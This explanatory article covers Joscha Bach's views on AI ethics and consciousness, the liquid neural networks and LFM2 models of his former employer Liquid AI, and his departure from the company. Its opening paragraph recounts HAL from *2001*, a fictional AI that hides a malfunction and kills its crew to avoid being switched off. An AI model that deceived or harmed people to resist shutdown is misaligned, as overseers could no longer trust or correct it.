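Morhardt also asked about machines that turn against people, and mentioned HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Bach told the story from HAL's side, as a machine only a few years old that hasn't learned when it can trust people. HAL hides a malfunction because it fears that the crew will turn it off. Once it has lied, it is sure they will, so it kills them. In Bach's view, HAL's basic problem is that it doesn't know whether the crew will share its purposes.

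This fits his definition of ethics as the "negotiation of conflicts of interest under conditions of shared purpose". He said that there is no ethics without shared purposes, and that those purposes need to be justified by some idea of a harmonious and sustainable world. The definition explains well why colleagues or citizens owe each other fairness, but it is less good at explaining a person's duties to an animal, or to an enemy whose aims are entirely opposed to theirs. Bach could say that even enemies share some purpose, such as a world worth living in after the war, but a purpose that broad gives little guidance about what each side may do.

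Bach thought most discussion of AI ethics was immature because it asked how to be a good person rather than what kind of world people want. Whether to use facial recognition, for example, depends on complicated details of where and why it is used. In the extended version of the interview, which Intel released after ChatGPT appeared, he also criticised the ethics statements that researchers put at the start of their papers. They reminded him of East Germany, where applicants for mathematics grants had to invoke the leading role of the working class.

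Bach wanted competent people to hold these discussions away from social media. Morhardt objected that small groups of experts can talk themselves into ideas the wider public would rightly reject. Bach agreed that history was full of such cases. He favoured institutions like medical schools, which are open to anyone who can meet their standards, but said he didn't know how to keep a debate both open and good.

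## Liquid AI: compact networks built from differential equations

Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus founded Liquid AI, which launched publicly in December 2023. They had worked together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a new kind of neural network, which Bach traced to Hasani's doctoral research. Liquid AI set out to save computing by making the network itself more efficient, rather than by moving knowledge out of it as Intel's Thrill-K design did.

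### How a liquid neuron works

Unlike an ordinary artificial neuron, which produces its output at once, a liquid neuron has a state that changes continuously, and a differential equation sets how fast. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, used this one:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

Here x is the neuron's state, t is time, and dx/dt is the rate at which the state changes. f is the strength of the incoming signal, which a small neural network computes from the current input and the neurons' states. τ is the neuron's time constant when f is zero, and A is a learned value. The first term pulls the state back towards zero, and in the second term the signal pulls it towards A.

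A time constant is the time a neuron takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its resting value. For a steady signal, the time constant equals τ/(1 + τf), and setting dx/dt to zero gives a resting value of fA/(1/τ + f). When τ and A are both 1, an f of 0.25 gives a time constant of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and a resting value of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Raising f to 4 changes the time constant to 1/5 = 0.2 and the resting value to 4/5 = 0.8. The stronger signal makes the neuron settle four times as high and respond four times as fast. "Liquid" refers to this changing speed. In the simple spiking neuron described earlier, old signals fade at a fixed rate.

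Hasani and colleagues also proved that the state and the time constant stay within fixed limits. When A is 1, the state stays between 0 and 1 however large the input becomes, which is useful in a robot whose sensors may produce extreme readings.

"Liquid Time-constant Networks" describes the equation as loosely related to models of nerve cells in small animals. Bach gave a different motive on Manifold, saying that Hasani wanted a more efficient way than neural networks to represent the programs that training searches for. However, a liquid network is still a neural network, and the term f in its equation is itself the output of one.

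The equation is hard to solve because f depends on x, so a computer must approximate the solution in small steps. The team later developed the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), which uses a formula to calculate an approximate later state directly. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a CfC is as accurate as the original network but needs much less computation. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that a CfC needs as much computation as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard design for sequences before the transformer.

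### How much a liquid neuron can express

Bach said in his 2024 interview that a liquid neuron expresses more per unit of compute than an ordinary one, that the same data and training goal produce "functionally the same model", and that this model can run on much smaller hardware.

The founders had tested the expressiveness of liquid networks in 2020, before they had a product. They gave networks with random weights an input of a point moving around a circle and measured the length of the path each network's activity traced. A longer path suggests that a network can turn a simple input into a more complex output. Liquid networks traced longer paths than two other continuous-time designs in most settings.

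The networks were untrained, so the experiment measured their potential, not any useful skill. It also didn't hold computation constant. With one common choice of f, the liquid network averaged 9.2 solver steps per input, compared with 4.1 for an older continuous-time network and 0.6 for a neural ODE, a simpler design. With another choice, the figures were 81, 4.1 and 0.6. The founders built a faster solver for their practical tests but acknowledged that the extra expressiveness required more time and memory. The experiment therefore supports Bach's claim per neuron but not per unit of compute, for which the later CfC is better evidence.

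The practical results were mixed. Liquid networks did best on four of seven prediction tasks. Their error on road traffic was 0.099, compared with 0.169 for the LSTM, which came second. They detected whether a room was occupied with 94.63% accuracy, compared with 94.54% for the next best model, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The LSTM was better at recognising handwritten digits presented as a sequence, with 98.41% accuracy compared with 97.57% for the liquid network.

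Hasani and colleagues also warned that their networks were not an obvious choice for learning connections across long stretches of time. Training passes an error signal backwards through the sequence, and the signal can shrink at every step, which is a serious problem for long texts. If each step keeps 90% of the signal, only about 0.003% remains after 100 steps.

### What Liquid AI's language models contain

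Liquid AI announced its first liquid foundation models (LFMs) in September 2024. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) described their architecture as liquid neural networks. That description does not fit the second generation, LFM2, whose design the company set out in its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025).

Liquid AI's engineers chose the LFM2 design through an automated search over many kinds of layer, including CfC and Liquid-S4, which adds a liquid component to another efficient sequence layer. They trained each candidate on a reference dataset, scored it on more than 50 internal evaluations, and measured its speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop processor. An earlier search had relied on indirect measures, such as how well a model predicted text, but these did not reliably indicate the model's usefulness or its speed on a real device.

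The search repeatedly favoured a simple mix of gated short convolutions and attention, with neither of the liquid layers. Adding state-space layers, the family that includes Liquid-S4, didn't improve overall quality and usually made the models slower or increased their memory use.

A gated short convolution mixes each token (a word or piece of a word) with the two before it. For a single number in the network's representation, and leaving out a final mixing step, the calculation is:

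output = C × (k₀B₀h₀ + k₁B₁h₁ + k₂B₂h₂)

The h's are values for the current token and the two preceding ones, and the k's are weights fixed by training. The network computes the gates, B and C, from the tokens. If B₁ is close to zero, the previous token contributes almost nothing.

The gates let the input control how the layer responds, as f does in a liquid neuron. But the layer has no differential equation or time constant, and it reaches back only two tokens, so LFM2 needs attention to connect distant words. Six of the 16 layers use attention in the model with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, mostly weights), as do eight of the 30 in the 2.6-billion-parameter model.

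Liquid AI says that LFM2 "draws inspiration" from liquid networks, and *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* also calls it liquid-inspired. LFM2's language models do not use the equation. They keep only the general idea of an input-dependent response, which is not unique to liquid networks, since LSTMs had gates in the 1990s.

Bach spoke a year before this report came out, so he may have fairly described the research the company started from. The result is still awkward for his view that general intelligence will need a different algorithm from the transformer, because his employer's search kept the transformer's central operation. But the engineers were looking for small, fast models among known types of layer, so they could not have found an entirely new kind of algorithm.

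### Whether different networks learn the same thing

Bach's claim that a liquid network learns functionally the same model as another network applies the universality hypothesis to a product. If the claim were true, a customer could switch to a cheaper network without losing anything.

The founders' early experiments don't support the convergence claim. On the traffic task, the neural ODE's error was 1.512, about 15 times that of the liquid network trained on the same data. Bach could reply that convergence needs larger networks and more data than these experiments used. Hasani and colleagues proved that a large enough liquid network can follow a very broad class of changing systems as closely as desired for a limited time. But their proof doesn't show that training will find the weights needed to do this.

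LFM2 offers some support at a larger scale. The designs Liquid AI selected ran faster than ones with more attention and matched or beat them on the company's overall quality score. However, models with equal average scores can still have different abilities. The *LFM2 Technical Report* cites research in which networks without attention sometimes predicted text as well as transformers but were worse at copying passages and at finding a detail far back in a document.

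For example, suppose a network reads a phone book and is then asked for one number. A network with a fixed amount of working memory has to compress the entries as it reads, before the question arrives. A network with attention keeps information about every entry and can look back after the question arrives. The two might predict ordinary prose equally well, but only the network with attention would reliably find the number. Bach's claim is therefore too strong as he put it, though different networks can come close enough for many tasks.

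### Speed and memory on a phone

Liquid AI tested LFM2 against other small open models on a Samsung Galaxy S25, using only the phone's main processor. The speeds below are in tokens per second with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens. The knowledge test, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and the mathematics test, GSM8K, has school word problems.

| Model | Reading speed | Writing speed | Knowledge | Mathematics |
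|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 335 | 69.8 | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 229 | 54.6 | 46.6% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 377 | 67.5 | 40.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 140 | 39.7 | 59.1% | 51.4% |
| LFM2-2.6B | 143 | 33.8 | 64.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57 | 17.2 | 72.3% | 68.5% |

LFM2-1.2B was faster than Llama-3.2-1B and scored higher on both tests. Gemma-3-1B processed input faster and scored slightly higher on mathematics, but much lower on knowledge. LFM2-2.6B ran about twice as fast as Qwen3-4B and did better on the word problems, but Qwen3-4B scored much higher on knowledge. On a harder version of the knowledge test, Qwen3-4B scored 52.3% and LFM2-2.6B scored 26.0%.

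All six models ran on the same phone, so LFM2's advantage here was speed. It also saves memory on long texts, because an attention layer stores keys and values for every earlier token, whereas a short convolution needs only the last few tokens. At LFM2-1.2B's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, its six attention layers need about 0.4 gigabytes for these keys and values at 16-bit precision. If all 16 layers used the same kind of attention, they would need about 1.1 gigabytes.

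The largest LFM2 model has 8.3 billion parameters but also saves computation, by using only 1.5 billion of them for each token and selecting a few specialised parts of the network each time. It generated 48.6 tokens per second on the phone, faster than the 2.6-billion-parameter model, but the phone still has to store all 8.3 billion parameters.

These results support a modest version of Bach's hardware claim. Liquid AI's models are often up to twice as fast as similar ones on phones and laptops, but they are not small equivalents of large models. The company says they cannot match the largest models' breadth, and it does not claim the design is the best for servers handling many users at once. Liquid neurons are not directly responsible for the gains, since the language models don't contain them.

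### Small models and small amounts of data

The sparse intelligence that Bach hopes for would also need far less data, but Liquid AI trained even the 350-million-parameter LFM2 model on 11 trillion tokens, over 31,000 per parameter. A person reading a million tokens a day would need about 30,000 years to read that many.

LFM2 was also trained to match the probabilities that a larger model, the company's earlier LFM1-7B, gave to the 32 most likely next tokens. These probabilities give a small model more information than the correct next token alone, but the larger model has to be trained first.

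Bach's alternative starts from how a brain might organise itself. He thinks of neurons as little animals that can be trained with rewards. He asked Manifold's listeners to imagine the skull as a dark room and the neurons as puppies that can only bark at one another. No puppy knows what the barks mean, but each gets fed if it responds in the right way. Together they must agree on a language that new puppies can learn, and the system they form finds food for them all.

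He suspects this works because of a drive towards coherence, in which the parts of a mind adjust until their accounts of the world agree. He compared it to energy-based models, a type of AI that tries to reduce "energy", a measure of the mismatch between features. If the eyes place a barking dog on the left and the ears place it on the right, the energy is high until one location is revised to match the other.

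This would be a different training goal from predicting the next token, and Bach believes consciousness is part of how the brain achieves it. He described no experiment showing that such a system would learn from less data. Using liquid neurons doesn't test this either, because they change how a network responds to its input and leave its training goal the same.

### Bach's work as a strategist

Bach described his job as mostly practical. He followed what other AI companies were doing and helped decide what Liquid AI should do next. He was also working out how to build an efficient fine-tuning pipeline and how to find customers for the company's networks. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. A good pipeline makes this cheap enough to repeat for each customer, which matters to a company selling small models because they are more likely to need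 specialising.

Liquid AI later released versions of LFM2 for jobs such as extracting data from documents and calling other software. Bach's account of his work fits that direction but doesn't connect him to any particular model. He credited the liquid network to Hasani and said his own role was different from machine learning development. He missed writing code, but described that development as tinkering and many small improvements, "not so much a philosophical project". The Chaos Computer Club (CCC) still listed him as working at Liquid AI in its 2024 speaker profile.

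### The machine consciousness institute

Bach wanted an institute to study whether machines can be conscious. He told Manifold that companies were a poor place for this research. He knew people at OpenAI and Google who were interested, but said their employers had business and political reasons not to admit to such work, especially without a clear use for it. Hsu added that a company trying to raise billions of dollars might not welcome the answers.

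When Hsu asked whether he would leave to work on consciousness full time, Bach said he would have to work out how to split his time. He saw the two roles as partly complementary, but thought the institute needed him more because so few people were working on the problem. He chose San Francisco because he had found people in Europe sceptical about machine consciousness and people in Boston uninterested in it. By 2025 he was executive director of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness.

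The institute's subject depends on computationalism, the view that the right computation is enough for a mind. Bach defended this view by criticising integrated information theory, neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's proposal that consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another. Bach understands the theory to imply that an ordinary computer cannot be conscious, but a chip wired more like a brain might be.

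Bach objected that an ordinary computer can simulate the brain-like chip exactly, given enough time and memory. If the chip reports that it has experiences, the simulation will produce the same report through the same sequence of steps. Tononi would have to call the first report true and the second false. Bach concluded that, in that case, the chip's experience could not have caused its report.

A defender of Tononi could answer that the physical causes differ even if the computation doesn't, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. This reply is consistent, but if it is right, it's hard to see how anyone could learn about consciousness from what a system says or does. Bach has a similar problem. He admitted that he didn't know how to distinguish real experience from a convincing imitation, and the most decisive test he could suggest was to connect a machine to a person so closely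 that the person experienced it as part of themselves.

### The end of the post

In November 2025, a committee of the US House of Representatives released emails that Bach had exchanged with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in 2016. The Boston Globe reported that Bach had made racist and sexist claims in them. Bach replied on Substack that month that ethnicity does not cause cognitive differences, and that his remarks came from a private discussion about neuroplasticity that was scientifically untenable. Liquid AI ended its collaboration with him after the emails were released, the Austrian newspaper Der Standard reported on 21 January 2026.
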